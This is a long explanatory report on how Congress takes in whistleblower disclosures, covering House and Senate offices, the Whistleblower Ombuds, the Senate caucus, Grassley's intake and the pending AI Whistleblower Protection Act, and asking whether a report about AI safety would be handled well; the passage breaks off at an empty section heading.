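# How Congress Takes In Whistleblower Reports, and Whether It Could Handle One About AI Safety

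## Who in Congress can take a report from a company employee?

A whistleblower is a person who discloses evidence of wrongdoing or danger that they learned about through their work. Some whistleblowers take that evidence to a regulator or a journalist, and others take it to the United States Congress, which consists of a House of Representatives with 435 voting members and a Senate with 100. Congress writes federal law, and to do that well it also investigates government and industry. This work, called oversight, depends heavily on people inside the institutions under investigation.

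The Office of the Whistleblower Ombuds, a House office that advises congressional staff, says whistleblowers usually come to Congress to start or assist an investigation, to argue for a change in the law, or to make a problem public through a lawmaker's platform. Many also want guidance and support.

Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican and one of the best-known advocates of whistleblowers in Congress, said that the whistleblowers he deals with come mostly from government and only sometimes from the private sector (Chuck Grassley's office, *Grassley Discusses AI Whistleblower Protection Act During A Starting Point Interview*, 2025). Employees of artificial intelligence developers are a newer group of whistleblowers. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes a June 2024 open letter in which 13 current and former employees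 of OpenAI and Google DeepMind complained that confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing their concerns.

Congress has no central office that logs disclosures, checks them and sends them to the right place. A whistleblower has to choose among more than 500 lawmakers' offices and several dozen committees. The Office of the Whistleblower Ombuds advises whistleblowers that congressional offices have no obligation to work with them, that each Member decides how far to help, and that offices have far more work than they can get through. A whistleblower may wait a long time for an answer or never get one.

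### Member offices, casework and oversight

A Member office is the personal staff of one Representative or one senator. A Representative may hire up to 18 permanent employees and has to divide them between Washington and the home district. A senator's staff is larger and grows with the state's population. An aide in Washington who covers technology often covers several other subjects too.

A Member office has no fixed subject area, so it can listen to anyone about any topic, though by custom it helps its own constituents and refers other people to their own Member. It can write to a company with questions, but it can't force the company to answer.

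Much of these offices' work for the public is casework, which means helping individual constituents with problems that nearly always involve a federal agency, such as a late benefit payment or a lost passport application. The caseworker asks the constituent to sign a privacy release, writes to the agency and passes on the reply. Staff who do oversight instead examine what an institution has done, and they treat one person's problem mainly as evidence.

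A single tip can easily involve both casework and oversight. Suppose an engineer at an AI developer loses her job after objecting that the company cut short a safety test. She files a retaliation complaint with the Department of Labor, hears nothing for months and writes to her Representative. If her email opens with the safety test, it reads as oversight, and someone in Washington should see it. If it opens with the stalled complaint, it reads as casework, and a caseworker in the district will ask the department for an update. The caseworker can do that well without forming a view about the test, so the risk is that nobody follows up on the safety concern.

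This is presumably why the Office of the Whistleblower Ombuds tells whistleblowers to say clearly whether they want an investigation, help against retaliation, or both. The Ombuds also suggests choosing an office based on the committee's jurisdiction, the lawmaker's past work or stated interest in the subject, a good record with earlier whistleblowers, or whether the lawmaker represents the whistleblower's state or district.

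### Committee offices

Committees do most of the serious investigating in Congress. A committee office is the staff of a committee or subcommittee. Unlike a Member office, it has a jurisdiction, meaning the subjects over which the chamber has given it authority. Its staff usually know those subjects better than a Member's personal aides do, and the larger committees employ lawyers and investigators who work only on oversight.

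Jurisdiction complicates a report about AI because the House divides the subject among many committees. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) describes the Great American AI Act, a 269-page draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released in June 2026. As a single bill, it would have gone to as many as eight House committees, so they split it into 11 bills. The research bills went to the Science, Space and Technology Committee, while the safety rules for the most powerful models went to Energy and Commerce, which handles communications and consumer protection. Committees' jurisdiction over bills does not exactly match what they choose to investigate, but an employee with evidence about an unsafe model faces a similar problem. Several committees could plausibly claim the matter, but each could just as plausibly decide that it belongs to another.

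Each committee's staff is also divided by party. The majority party in the chamber supplies the chair and employs most of the staff. The minority party has a smaller staff under its senior member, called the ranking member. The two staffs sometimes investigate together, but at other times they have little contact.

The congressional offices that can take a report differ most in their power to issue a subpoena, a formal order to hand over documents or to testify. House and Senate rules give this power to committees and subcommittees, not to individual lawmakers. In the House, most committees let the chair issue subpoenas alone. Senate committees more often require the ranking member's consent or a vote. Minority staff can interview sources, write letters and publish reports, but they cannot compel a company to produce anything unless the majority agrees.

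In practice, most requests to companies are letters, and many companies answer them. But companies treat a letter from a chair differently from one from a ranking member, because their lawyers know that only the chair's letter could lead to a subpoena.

The Office of the Whistleblower Ombuds advises whistleblowers not to hand over documents when they first contact Congress. To limit their legal exposure, it recommends that they instead summarize the problem and write a "roadmap" of the documents Congress could request. A roadmap is most useful to an office that can compel the company to produce those documents.

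### Support offices and caucuses

Two other kinds of body have names that could mislead an outsider. One is the support office, which serves lawmakers and their staff. The relevant example is the Ombuds office, which is nonpartisan and advises House offices on working with whistleblowers from government and from companies. It cannot accept disclosures itself, so a whistleblower who finds its website has to send evidence elsewhere.

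A caucus is a voluntary group of lawmakers with a shared interest. It has no jurisdiction or subpoena power, and usually no staff except those its members lend it. The Senate has a caucus devoted to whistleblower protection. In November 2026, House lawmakers from both parties launched the AI Safety and Innovation Caucus with more than two dozen members. According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), the caucus plans to act as a rapid-response body when AI systems malfunction or are compromised, using its members' contacts in industry, government and the intelligence community to work out the cause. That would be closer to technical assessment than anything a typical Member office attempts. So far it is only a plan, and companies could refuse to cooperate without penalty.

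The powers of each kind of body look like this:

| Body | Can it receive a disclosure? | Can it investigate? | Can it compel documents? | Can it promise confidentiality? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Member office | Yes, on any subject | Informally, by asking questions and writing letters | No | Yes, by agreement with the source |
| Committee office, majority | Yes, normally within its jurisdiction | Yes | Yes, by subpoena under the committee's rules | Yes, by agreement with the source |
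| Committee office, minority | Yes, normally within its jurisdiction | Yes, where people cooperate | Not without the majority | Yes, by agreement with the source |
| Support office (the Ombuds office) | No | No | No | Yes, for inquiries, which it treats as confidential |
| Caucus | Not as a body, though its members' own offices can | No formal power | No | Only through a member's own office |

A "yes" in the last column means the office can make a promise, which is weaker than a legal guarantee. A whistleblower is better off agreeing on terms with each office before saying much.

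### What the law protects

Federal protection for private employees who inform Congress varies by industry. Most are covered by one or more statutes for their sector, but the Office of the Whistleblower Ombuds explains that these differ in the misconduct covered, the audiences a worker may safely tell, the proof required and the remedies available. The deadline for a retaliation claim can be as short as 30 days, as it is under the Occupational Safety and Health Act. No federal statute is specific to employees of AI developers, or even to the technology industry. These workers may be able to use laws that Congress wrote for other purposes, such as the Occupational Safety and Health Act, which concerns workplace safety, or the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which concerns fraud against shareholders. Neither is well suited to a researcher who thinks a model is dangerous but cannot point to a broken law,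 and Sayidali and colleagues note that the employees who signed the 2024 letter were in this position. Even a good statute mostly protects the worker's job, and may do little against an employer who sues for defamation.

The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) would fill much of this gap. Grassley and five colleagues from both parties introduced the bill on 15 May 2025. It would bar employers from retaliating against current or former employees and contractors who report a breach of federal law involving AI, a security lapse that could let someone steal advanced AI technology, or a failure to respond to a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security. Workers who proved retaliation would get their jobs back with double back pay, and no employment contract could waive those rights.

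The clause about danger matters most because it covers conduct that is still legal. The bill would protect reports to "any Member of Congress or any committee of Congress," so an employee would not lose protection by choosing a committee without jurisdiction. The bill does not list the Ombuds office or the caucuses.

The bill has support but has made little progress. It was referred to the Senate Committee on Health, Education, Labor and Pensions (HELP), not to the Judiciary Committee, which Grassley chairs. The Judiciary Committee announced in *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act* that 22 groups had written to HELP's chairman, Bill Cassidy, in support. LegisLetter's bill tracker, *S. 1792* (2026), showed no formal step after the original referral as of its June 2026 update. In late September Grassley tried to bypass the committee by asking the Senate for unanimous consent,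 which a single objection can block. Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) described the bill as still pending on 5 November.

No later action on the bill was known as of early December 2026, so AI employees still have no federal statute of their own. If both chambers do not pass the bill before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, it will lapse and a sponsor will have to reintroduce it.

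### Who holds the subpoenas from January 2027

Democrats won majorities in both chambers in the November 2026 elections and will take control when the new Congress meets in January. Hakeem Jeffries of New York is set to become Speaker of the House. On 1 December, Lau and colleagues put the Democrats ahead by at least 259 to 173 in the House and by 56 to 44 in the Senate. Before the elections, Republicans held the House by 218 to 212 and the Senate by 53 to 47, according to Financial Express' *US Midterms 2026* (2026).

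Every committee chair passes from a Republican to a Democrat, along with the subpoena power and the larger share of the staff. Grassley will no longer chair Judiciary, and Cassidy leaves the Senate because Julia Letlow won his Louisiana seat. An employee who spent the autumn talking to majority staff may find that those staffers are now in the minority and unable to issue subpoenas, or that they have lost their jobs, because a party that loses control has to shrink its committee staff. What the employee told one party's investigators may not reach the other's.

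Democratic staff who could only ask for information in December can demand it in January, so companies that receive their letters in the meantime have reason to answer with that in mind. Many Democrats are eager to use this power. Senator Ed Markey of Massachusetts joked on election night that printing the coming subpoenas would require new forests.

It is not yet clear whether the new majority will create an AI committee, which would at least give AI employees an obvious place to start. Jeffries declined in October to rule one out for the House, but Lau and colleagues cite a Semafor report that some of the Democrats due to lead committees were trying to stop it, because a new committee could take over part of their territory. In the other chamber, Senator Chris Van Hollen of Maryland, who had backed a joint committee on AI, lost the contest for Democratic leader on 1 December to Chuck Schumer,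 who has not taken a position on it.

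## What does the House whistleblower office do?

The Office of the Whistleblower Ombuds is the only House office that works full time on whistleblowing. It advises House staff, who may not know what to do when an engineer emails them about a dangerous product. Unlike a typical ombudsman, it does not take complaints from the public.

### Origin and mandate

The House created the office on 9 January 2019, in the rules package it adopted after Democrats won the majority. Setting it up took about a year, and *Annual Report 2020* (Devine, Jones and Whitty, 2020) covers 2020 as its first year of operation. Shanna Devine, the office's director, and her staff write all of its annual reports. They did most of their work in 2020 remotely because of the pandemic. The office spent only about $133,000 of its $750,000 budget in fiscal 2020.

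The office was originally called the Office of the Whistleblower Ombudsman. Devine and her deputies mention the change to "Ombuds" without explaining it, but the likely reason is gender neutrality, since the rules the House adopted in January 2021 replaced gendered terms in much of its rulebook. The same rules made the office's position more secure, and *2021 Annual Report* (Devine, Jones and colleagues, 2021) describes them as codifying it.

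The House rules require the office to issue best practices for whistleblower intake and to train House offices in it. Intake covers the steps from first contact to a recorded decision on what to do with a tip. The training includes how to set up a reporting system, keep sources confidential, follow the relevant laws and protect the information they provide. The Committee on House Administration, which manages the chamber's internal affairs, directs the office's policy.

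Neither task involves handling a case, and the office cannot receive or investigate disclosures. The annual reports do not give the House's reason for this limit, but a plausible one is political. A nonpartisan office that took in evidence would have to decide which committee should get it, and whether to give it to the majority's investigators, the minority's or both. An office that only gives advice avoids those decisions, and staff from either party can call it without worrying that a promising tip will reach the other party.

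The drawback is that nobody sees related complaints together. Suppose three employees of the same AI developer each wrote to a different Representative about the same faulty safety test. All three offices might ask the Ombuds office for advice. But its consultations are confidential and its mandate does not include connecting related cases, so each Representative could continue to think the complaint was the only one.

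### What House staff can ask for

The office offers House staff four services, all of them voluntary.

Training reaches more people than the office's other services. The standard course covers how to manage a relationship with a whistleblower, organize a case, protect information and find the relevant law. Staff can take it live through the Congressional Staff Academy, the House's training program for its own employees, and can add shorter recorded courses to earn a certificate. In the office's surveys for 2020 and 2021, some staff suggested making the training compulsory, but it remains optional.

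In a case consultation, an aide describes a particular whistleblower's situation and the Ombuds staff suggest how to proceed. The Office of the Whistleblower Ombuds' *Congressional Services* lists the usual subjects, including confidentiality, the laws that might apply, and the committees or agencies that might take on the matter. The help can be quite detailed; one legislative assistant reported that Ombuds staff had reviewed an email to a whistleblower.

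The office built an online tool that lists the House committees that may have jurisdiction over a disclosure. According to *2022 Annual Report* (Devine, Jones and Whitty, 2022), the tool considers which committees oversee the relevant whistleblower law and which have general authority over the subject. It would work poorly for an AI safety disclosure because there is no whistleblower law for AI employees, so the tool would have to rely on general authority over AI, which many committees share.

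The office also helps with "intake process development", which means deciding, before any whistleblower appears, who in an office will read tips, how to rank them, when to refer them elsewhere and how to follow up. Much of the help consists of templates that an office can copy, such as the Office of the Whistleblower Ombuds' *Template Whistleblower Online Intake Form*. The Office of Representative Walberg, a Michigan Republican, has a form on its website with nearly the same wording and a pointer to the Ombuds office. This is a small piece of evidence, but it is more concrete than most because it shows that a Member office has used the advice. It does not show how well Walberg's staff handle the submissions.

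The last service is called technical legislative expertise, where "technical" refers to drafting whistleblower laws, not to engineering. The Office of the Whistleblower Ombuds tracks bills, comments on drafts and publishes standards for a good whistleblower law, but takes no position on whether a bill should pass. Its *Best Practice Whistleblower Legislation Standards* recommends protecting disclosures to clearly identified independent audiences such as Congress. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act would meet that standard.

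### What a whistleblower gets from it

Some whistleblowers contact the office anyway. It may send them general guidance from its website: a page of "survival tips," advice on approaching Congress, and a list of agencies and private organizations that might help. The Office of the Whistleblower Ombuds' *Resources for Whistleblowers* links to nonprofits experienced in such cases, some of which provide lawyers. These links are probably the most useful on the page for an employee of an AI developer, because many of the government bodies listed are inspectors general, who oversee federal agencies and would have little to do with a private company unless it had a government contract.

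Other groups pass on the Ombuds office's advice. *Working with Policymakers as a Whistleblower* (2022), a guide from the whistleblower support organization The Signals Network, includes a checklist adapted from the office's own, so the office's work can help people who have never heard of it.

The office doesn't represent whistleblowers. It won't contact a committee on their behalf, keep their evidence safe, or press a slow Member office for an answer. Whistleblowers who need that help have to find a lawyer or a support group.

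### Its size and reach

In 2025 the office had four full-time employees, the most that the Committee on House Administration allows. Congress gave the office $1.25 million. The *2025 Annual Report* (Devine, Jones and colleagues, 2025) puts its spending for the calendar year at about $908,000, including $789,000 for personnel. Printing was the largest other cost, because the office mails manuals and desk guides to Members' offices in Washington and around the country.

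The percentages in the 2025 report imply a total of just under 490 House offices, counting both Member and committee offices. Ombuds staff had direct contact with 83% of them, and 67% used at least one of the four services. In more than half, someone took a training course. Over the year, the Ombuds office gave 258 case consultations to 136 offices (about five a week), 603 consultations on intake to 225 offices, and one consultation on legislation.

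The office has also been recruiting Office Whistleblower Liaisons, staff members who act as its contacts inside other House offices. Its goal for 2025 was to have a liaison in half of all offices, and it reached 215, or 44%. That count includes people who are only a "point of contact," and Devine and colleagues do not say how many hold the formal title.

These are respectable numbers for four people, one of whom, the director, was on parental leave for part of the year. The office also closed from 1 October to 12 November 2025, when Congress failed to pass funding in time and much of the government shut down. House staff who were still working could watch the recorded courses, but for six weeks aides with a live case could not call the office for help. This is a real weakness in a service that people need at short notice, since a whistleblower may come forward during a shutdown.

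Use has grown a lot since the early years:

| Measure | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff who took the main training | About 421 (all trainings) | 341 | 350 | 468 |
| Case consultations | 60 | 139 | 189 | 258 |
| Intake consultations | Not reported | 76 | 129 | 603 |
| Consultations on legislation | Not reported | 3 | 12 | 1 |
| Offices with any direct contact | Not reported | 224 | 62% | 83% |
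| Offices that used a service | Not reported | Not reported | 50% | 67% |

The share of House offices that used a service from the whistleblower office rose from 50% in 2022 to 67% in 2025. The trend is easy to misread because the office has reported its reach in several ways. The 2022 report by Devine and colleagues gives a figure of two-thirds, but that covers both years of the 117th Congress, so it isn't directly comparable with the 2025 figure.

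The 83% figure also has two different meanings. According to a one-page summary from the Office of the Whistleblower Ombuds, 83% of House offices used a service during the 118th Congress, which ran from January 2023 to January 2025. In the 2025 report, 83% is the share of offices that had any direct interaction in a single year. That is a much looser test, and a conversation at one of the Ombuds staff's information tables in House buildings may be enough to meet it.

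### Does it make a difference?

These numbers measure the work of House staff and don't show what happened to the whistleblowers. The annual reports don't give the number of people who brought evidence to House offices, the share who came from private companies, how long they waited for a reply or whether their employers found out who they were. Readers also can't work out how many whistleblowers the 258 case consultations involved, because an aide might call several times about one person.

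Confidentiality explains part of this. An office that promises discretion can't publish case histories, and with so few AI cases, even a count might identify someone. But it could presumably report how many consultations concerned the public sector and how many the private sector, or how many led to a referral. Without such figures, outsiders can't tell whether the office has ever advised on a case involving an AI developer.

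The best available evidence of the office's results is its annual survey of staff who have dealt with it. In 2025, 89% of respondents were very satisfied and 84% felt more confident about working with whistleblowers. But only 15% of those asked (107 people) replied, and people who liked the service may well have been more willing to reply. Confidence is also a weak measure, since an aide can feel well prepared and still make a mistake that identifies a source.

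Only 8% of respondents, or about nine people, said their office had strengthened its intake processes since dealing with the Ombuds office, down from 37% in 2021 and 39% in 2022. This result deserves more attention than the satisfaction scores. Intake consultations rose from 76 to 603 over the same period, and if they were changing how offices work, one would expect the percentage to have risen too.

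There are several innocent explanations. The 2022 survey counted offices that had strengthened their processes "or will do so," so offices that only planned to could also say yes. In 2025 a larger share of respondents worked in district offices, and a district caseworker may not know whether the chief of staff has rewritten the procedures. Most respondents had used the training, and only 17% had used the intake service. Some offices may have fixed their procedures years ago and had nothing left to strengthen.

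About 18 respondents (17%) had used the intake service. Even if all nine people who reported an improvement were among them, about half of those who used the service did not report a better process. The survey is too small to prove that the service fails, but it provides no evidence that the 603 consultations improved intake in anywhere near 225 offices.

The whistleblower office averaged about 1.3 intake consultations for each office it advised in 2022, and 2.7 in 2025. Devine and colleagues attribute the growth in use to a push at the start of the new Congress, when they stressed the benefits of a sound process. Some of the extra consultations may have been long working sessions and others brief exchanges about a web form, but the 2025 report does not separate them.

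Staff comments are in some ways more informative than the scores. One respondent in 2025 said intake staff struggle to tell which messages might be whistleblower complaints, and asked for examples. The engineer's email about a safety test could end up with a caseworker as an employment dispute for this reason. An aide who does not recognize a disclosure will not call the Ombuds office about it, so good advice on the later steps may never be used. Other respondents wanted to see a case worked through from first contact to resolution, and staff have asked for more practical examples since the office's first survey.

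Outside assessments add little evidence. Whistleblower Network News' *Two Years Later, House Office of the Whistleblower Ombuds Reports Success* (2022) praised the office's "demonstrable successes," but relied on the office's own count of trainings and consultations and on similar praise from the National Taxpayers Union. There seems to be no independent study of whether whistleblowers fare better in congressional offices that take the ombuds's advice.

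The office very probably makes careful handling more likely. It provides free expertise that few Member offices have the resources to develop, and staff keep returning for it. One respondent to the 2021 survey recalled that before the office existed, staff had no manuals and nobody to call for guidance. But its influence depends on an aide noticing the problem, asking for advice and following it, and the office cannot require any of those steps.

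### What it tells staff about AI

The office publishes 14 short fact sheets on whistleblowing in particular sectors and related issues, including one titled *Tech Industry Whistleblowing*. In 2025 it mailed or delivered that sheet to House offices along with other materials. The sheet draws some attention to the tech sector among staff who might otherwise assume that whistleblowers work for the government.

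The Office of the Whistleblower Ombuds does not mention AI in its public descriptions of the fact sheet. Its *Gaps and Disparities in Whistleblower Law*, which links to the fact sheet, does not mention AI either, and mentions tech employees only as an example of workers without a dedicated statute. The office's 2025 annual report also does not discuss AI, although the AI Whistleblower Protection Act was pending for much of that year.

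*Gaps and Disparities* describes some risks that matter for AI workers. Most whistleblower laws do not stop an employer from investigating the whistleblower, and an investigation can last years and damage the person's credibility. The guide also points out that an organization may stay silent about another organization's illegal acts because it fears reprisals from its industry. Whistleblower laws mostly cover employees, so they would do little to protect an organization that spoke up. An outside firm that tests a developer's models, and depends on that developer for access and income, could easily be in this position.

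All of this is legal guidance. The fact sheets help an aide identify which law might protect a source, and a case consultation can help the aide find the right committee and avoid exposing the person. Neither is meant for judging whether a company rigged a safety evaluation or left a model's security too weak. In 2021 the office briefly had a fellow from TechCongress, a program that places technologists in Congress, but none of the four permanent jobs has a title that suggests technical work. In 2025 a deputy staff director praised the Ombuds staff for helping to handle an "incredibly complex and novel issue" appropriately, without saying what the issue was. Handling an issue appropriately is different from deciding whether a technical claim is true.

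The office probably could not hire an AI specialist without replacing someone or getting permission for a fifth post. Money seems to be less of an obstacle, since the office spent only 73% of its funding in 2025 and gave up about $380,000 of its fiscal 2024 money for other House priorities.

### Funding and renewal

The office's known funding ran out on 30 September 2026, the end of the fiscal year, and no figure for fiscal 2027 was available as of early December. When Congress has been late with its spending bills, it has usually passed a temporary law that keeps the office running at its previous funding level, which would be $1.25 million a year. The closure in autumn 2025 happened because Congress had not passed even a temporary law.

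The office also depends on the House keeping it in its rules. No permanent statute requires the House to have a whistleblower office, and each new House adopts its own rules when it first meets, usually the previous rules with some changes. The 2025 report therefore cites the current Congress's rules resolution as its authority. That authority ends with this Congress on 3 January 2027, so the next House will have to include the office in its own rules to keep it.

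The House seems unlikely to abolish the whistleblower office, especially with Democrats about to return to power. A Democratic majority created the office in 2019 and wrote it into the standing rules in 2021, and Republican majorities kept it in 2023 and 2025.

Turnover will probably cause more disruption than the vote on the rules. The Republican losses alone will bring new Representatives into more than 40 Member offices, and new Representatives usually bring in new staff. Retirements will add to that number, and committee staffs will change too. Many of the aides who took the training in 2025, or agreed to act as liaisons, will leave the House. The Ombuds office will have to train their replacements and recruit new liaisons just as new committee chairs begin to use their subpoena power and potential whistleblowers decide whom to approach.

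## What does the Senate have instead?

The Senate has no equivalent of the House's Ombuds office. Its best-known body for whistleblowers is the Senate Whistleblower Protection Caucus, which Grassley leads with Ron Wyden, a Democrat from Oregon. The caucus works on laws and doesn't appear to take tips, so a whistleblower who tries to contact it will in practice reach an individual senator's staff.

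### The caucus and its members

Grassley announced the caucus on 25 February 2015 at a press conference in the Senate Judiciary Committee's hearing room. Wilmoth (2015), in *Bipartisan Group of Senators Launches Whistleblower Protection Caucus*, lists five Republicans (Grassley, Ron Johnson, Mark Kirk, Deb Fischer and Thom Tillis) and five Democrats (Wyden, Barbara Boxer, Claire McCaskill, Tammy Baldwin and Ed Markey) as founding members. In *GAP Applauds Senate Whistleblower Protection Caucus* (2015), Government Accountability Project offered reporters interviews at the event with Robert MacLean and Peter Forcelli, two clients who had exposed problems at federal agencies.

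*Ten Years Running, Grassley, Wyden Lead Whistleblower Appreciation Day Resolution* (2023), from Senator Grassley's office, seems to contain the newest public list of members. The list, from July 2023, names 18 senators: nine Republicans, eight Democrats and one independent. Two of them, Tom Carper and Kyrsten Sinema, have since left the Senate. Tillis, Joni Ernst and Gary Peters did not run for re-election in 2026 and will leave in January. Grassley and Wyden were still in charge in March 2026, when Government Executive's *New bills would extend whistleblower protections to more feds* (2026) called them co-chairs, though other documents call Grassley the chair and Wyden the vice chair.

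In a letter to President Trump, Grassley said he founded the caucus to encourage other senators to strengthen whistleblower protections. There is no public sign that the caucus has its own employees, budget or intake channel.

### What the caucus does

Its most regular activity is a resolution that makes 30 July National Whistleblower Appreciation Day. The date marks a 1778 resolution of the Continental Congress, which declared that people had a duty to report official misconduct. By 2023, Grassley and Wyden had sponsored the modern version ten years in a row, and the Senate had passed it unanimously every time. The modern resolution encourages federal agencies to tell employees about their rights but creates no new ones.

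Members also sponsor bills, mostly about government workers. In March 2026 Grassley introduced two. One, which Wyden cosponsored, would make it easier to prove retaliation against federal employees whose normal job is to investigate and report wrongdoing. The other would require government corporations, such as the Tennessee Valley Authority, to say in their nondisclosure agreements that employees may still inform Congress.

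The AI Whistleblower Protection Act is an exception, since it covers private employees whether or not their company does government work. A narrower bill from Grassley and Peters would close gaps in protection for employees of government contractors, according to Capitol Releases, a website that republishes congressional press releases. It could help someone at an AI developer with a federal contract, depending on what they reported.

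The co-chairs have done more for private employees in court. They file amicus briefs, which are written arguments to the judges from people outside a case. Their best-known brief for a corporate whistleblower was in *Murray v. UBS*. Trevor Murray wrote research on mortgage-backed securities for clients of UBS, a bank. In January 2012 he told senior managers that the sales team was pressing him to slant his reports, and UBS fired him a month later. A jury awarded him $903,300. An appeals court overturned the verdict because the trial judge had not told the jury that Murray needed to prove UBS meant to retaliate.

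Grassley and Wyden argued in their *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2023) that Congress deliberately chose an easier test for employees in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. An employee has to show that the disclosure was a "contributing factor" in the dismissal. The employer then has to show, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed the person anyway. The Supreme Court ruled unanimously in February 2024 that employees don't have to prove retaliatory intent, according to *Federal Whistleblower Statutes Kansas Tort Lawyers Should Know About*. That makes it easier for an AI employee covered by Sarbanes-Oxley to win a retaliation case, but no more likely that someone in the Senate will read their warning.

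In October 2025, Grassley and Wyden made a similar argument for a federal employee, Kim Farrington, who wanted the Supreme Court to hear her case against the Department of Transportation. They joined three advocacy groups in a brief supporting her (Grassley and Wyden, 2025, *Brief of Amici Curiae*). The senators wanted the court to apply the "contributing factor" test in her case too (Capitol Releases, 2026). Their March 2026 bill would write that test into law for employees who report wrongdoing as part of their job.

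These briefs also show how little the caucus does as an organization. Grassley and Wyden signed them in their own names and used outside lawyers, including one from the Government Accountability Project in Murray's case. When Murray asked the Supreme Court a second time to take his case, Wyden (2025) supported him in *Brief of Amici Curiae* alongside four advocacy groups, but Grassley did not sign. The two senators didn't need a caucus to work together. Grassley, Wyden and colleagues (2014), in *Protecting Whistleblowers*, filed a joint Supreme Court brief five months before the caucus existed.

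The House has had a caucus of the same name. Two Democrats, Kathleen Rice and Jackie Speier, and two Republicans, Mike Coffman and Rod Blum, founded it in April 2016. They planned to advise other House offices on how to respond to disclosures, which is now the Ombuds office's job. All four founders have left the House, and it isn't clear whether the caucus is still active. If it is, a tip would probably still go to a Member's aide, because almost all the contacts on the Committee on House Administration's February 2026 list of caucuses work for individual Members.

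### Where a tip to the caucus goes

Members of the Senate caucus collect tips separately. *Whistleblowers*, from Senator Johnson's office, gives an email address at the Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, which Johnson chairs. The Democratic staff of the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee, where Peters is the senior Democrat, has an anonymous disclosure form on its website. Johnson's subcommittee is part of that committee, but a whistleblower who uses his address can't assume that Peters's staff will hear about it.

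So it matters which senator a whistleblower picks. Wyden has a longer record on private employers than the caucus's recent bills suggest. In the House, he sponsored legislation that led to whistleblower protections for nuclear workers, another group whose warnings can be highly technical. *Wyden, Grassley, Speier Push for Continued Protections Against Whistleblower Retaliation* (2016), from Wyden's office, describes a brief the three sent to the Department of Labor in a railway employee's case. He is also the senior Democrat on the Finance Committee and is likely to become its chair in January, which would give him more power to demand documents. But that committee deals mainly with taxes, trade and health programs, and little is publicly known about how Wyden's staff handle tips.

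### How Grassley's office takes tips

Grassley's office is much better documented. He has a personal staff, and until January he also directs the majority staff of the Judiciary Committee, which can use the committee's subpoena power. A promising tip can therefore move from a web form to investigators without leaving his control.

Senator Grassley's office has an online form for whistleblowers to report "wrongdoing within federal agencies or misuse of public dollars." It asks which government agency is involved and requires an email address so that staff can follow up. The wording is older than the caucus, as a January 2013 copy of the office's *Send Grassley Questions & Comments* invites whistleblowers to get in touch in the same terms.

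An engineer worried about a private company's AI model would struggle with this form. She could enter the company's name in the agency field, or name an agency that buys the model, but she might reasonably conclude that the office doesn't want her report. Other senators are more explicit. The Senate Budget Committee's *Whistleblowers* page says that its senior Democrat, Jeff Merkley, wants information about waste, fraud and abuse in "the public and private sectors." That doesn't clearly cover a dangerous product, but it does tell company employees that they may write.

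In practice, Grassley's office is open to more than its form suggests. People have sent him documents about OpenAI, for example. The form does not name the aides who read submissions, and Grassley doesn't seem to have published how many submissions they receive or how they rank them. His office has had specialists, though, including Tristan Leavitt, who was Grassley's chief adviser on whistleblower policy and now runs a whistleblower group called Empower Oversight.

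A complaint about Emil Bove shows how much depends on the senator's judgment. Trump had nominated Bove, a Justice Department official, as an appeals court judge, and the Judiciary Committee had to consider the nomination. In *Whistleblowers*, as published by Capitol Releases, Grassley (2025) said he received the complaint the morning before Bove's hearing, and that the New York Times had received it too. When one group accused Grassley of undermining the whistleblower, he replied that he appreciated the disclosure. "My door is open to anyone," he said, but he would not "jump at every allegation" as some people wanted.

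Any office that receives more tips than it can look into has to make choices like this. The difficulty here was that Grassley was responsible for both looking into the complaint and moving his own party's nominee through the committee. A whistleblower whose evidence is awkward for the chair's party has good reason to contact the minority staff as well.

### What the office says it has achieved

Grassley says he has helped restore a large number of careers. Capitol Releases (2025) put the total for that year at no fewer than 15 whistleblowers in November. Grassley (2026), in *Sunshine Week*, raised it to at least 16 over the past year and described the cases:

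| Agency | Whistleblowers | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| Internal Revenue Service | 2 | Promotion to leadership posts, March 2025 |
| Customs and Border Protection | 3 | Promotions, May 2025 |
| Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) | 10 | Compensation agreements, August 2025 |
| Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives | 1 | New job and a financial settlement, early 2026 |

All 16 worked for the federal government. Grassley says they suffered retaliation under President Biden. He got help for them from the Trump administration, which his party controls and which had a political interest in criticizing its predecessor. His methods might not work nearly as well against a company. A senator can press an agency through its funding and its leaders' confirmation hearings, but an AI developer's chief executive doesn't need Senate confirmation. The total also leaves out people who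 asked for help and didn't get it, so it isn't a success rate.

The only corporate case in Grassley's *Sunshine Week* speech concerns Credit Suisse, a Swiss bank that UBS has since bought. The Simon Wiesenthal Center, a Jewish human rights organization, told his office that the bank had obstructed an internal investigation into accounts with Nazi links. Grassley held a bipartisan Judiciary hearing in February 2026. He says it revealed at least 890 such accounts and showed that UBS had begun similar obstruction. The case shows that his staff can pursue a complicated corporate investigation for more than a year. But the disclosure he describes came from an outside organization, so it is little evidence of how the office would protect a current employee who brought documents from inside a company.

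Grassley's staff can handle large disclosures from government. He has published thousands of pages on Arctic Frost, an FBI investigation that became part of the criminal case over Trump's attempt to overturn the 2020 election. He says most of the pages came from whistleblowers.

Those sources had a legal advantage that company employees lack. A 1912 law protects federal employees' right to give Congress information, according to a Government Accountability Project statement reprinted in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Nonpartisan Whistleblower Advocacy Group Defends Grassley's Arctic Frost Whistleblowers* (2026). Classified material has to go through special procedures. The group took no position on whether the Arctic Frost allegations were true. No similar law covers all private employees, so an aide used to federal cases would have to check which protections apply, if any.

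Grassley's record on private-sector whistleblowers is stronger in legislation. He wrote amendments that strengthened the False Claims Act, which rewards people who report fraud against the government, and he wrote the law that created the whistleblower office at the Internal Revenue Service. His office credits the first law with saving taxpayers $72 billion and the second with saving more than $6 billion. Both can help company employees, but they focus on money owed to or taken from the government, which an unsafe AI model may not involve.

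### The dispute over the FBI settlements

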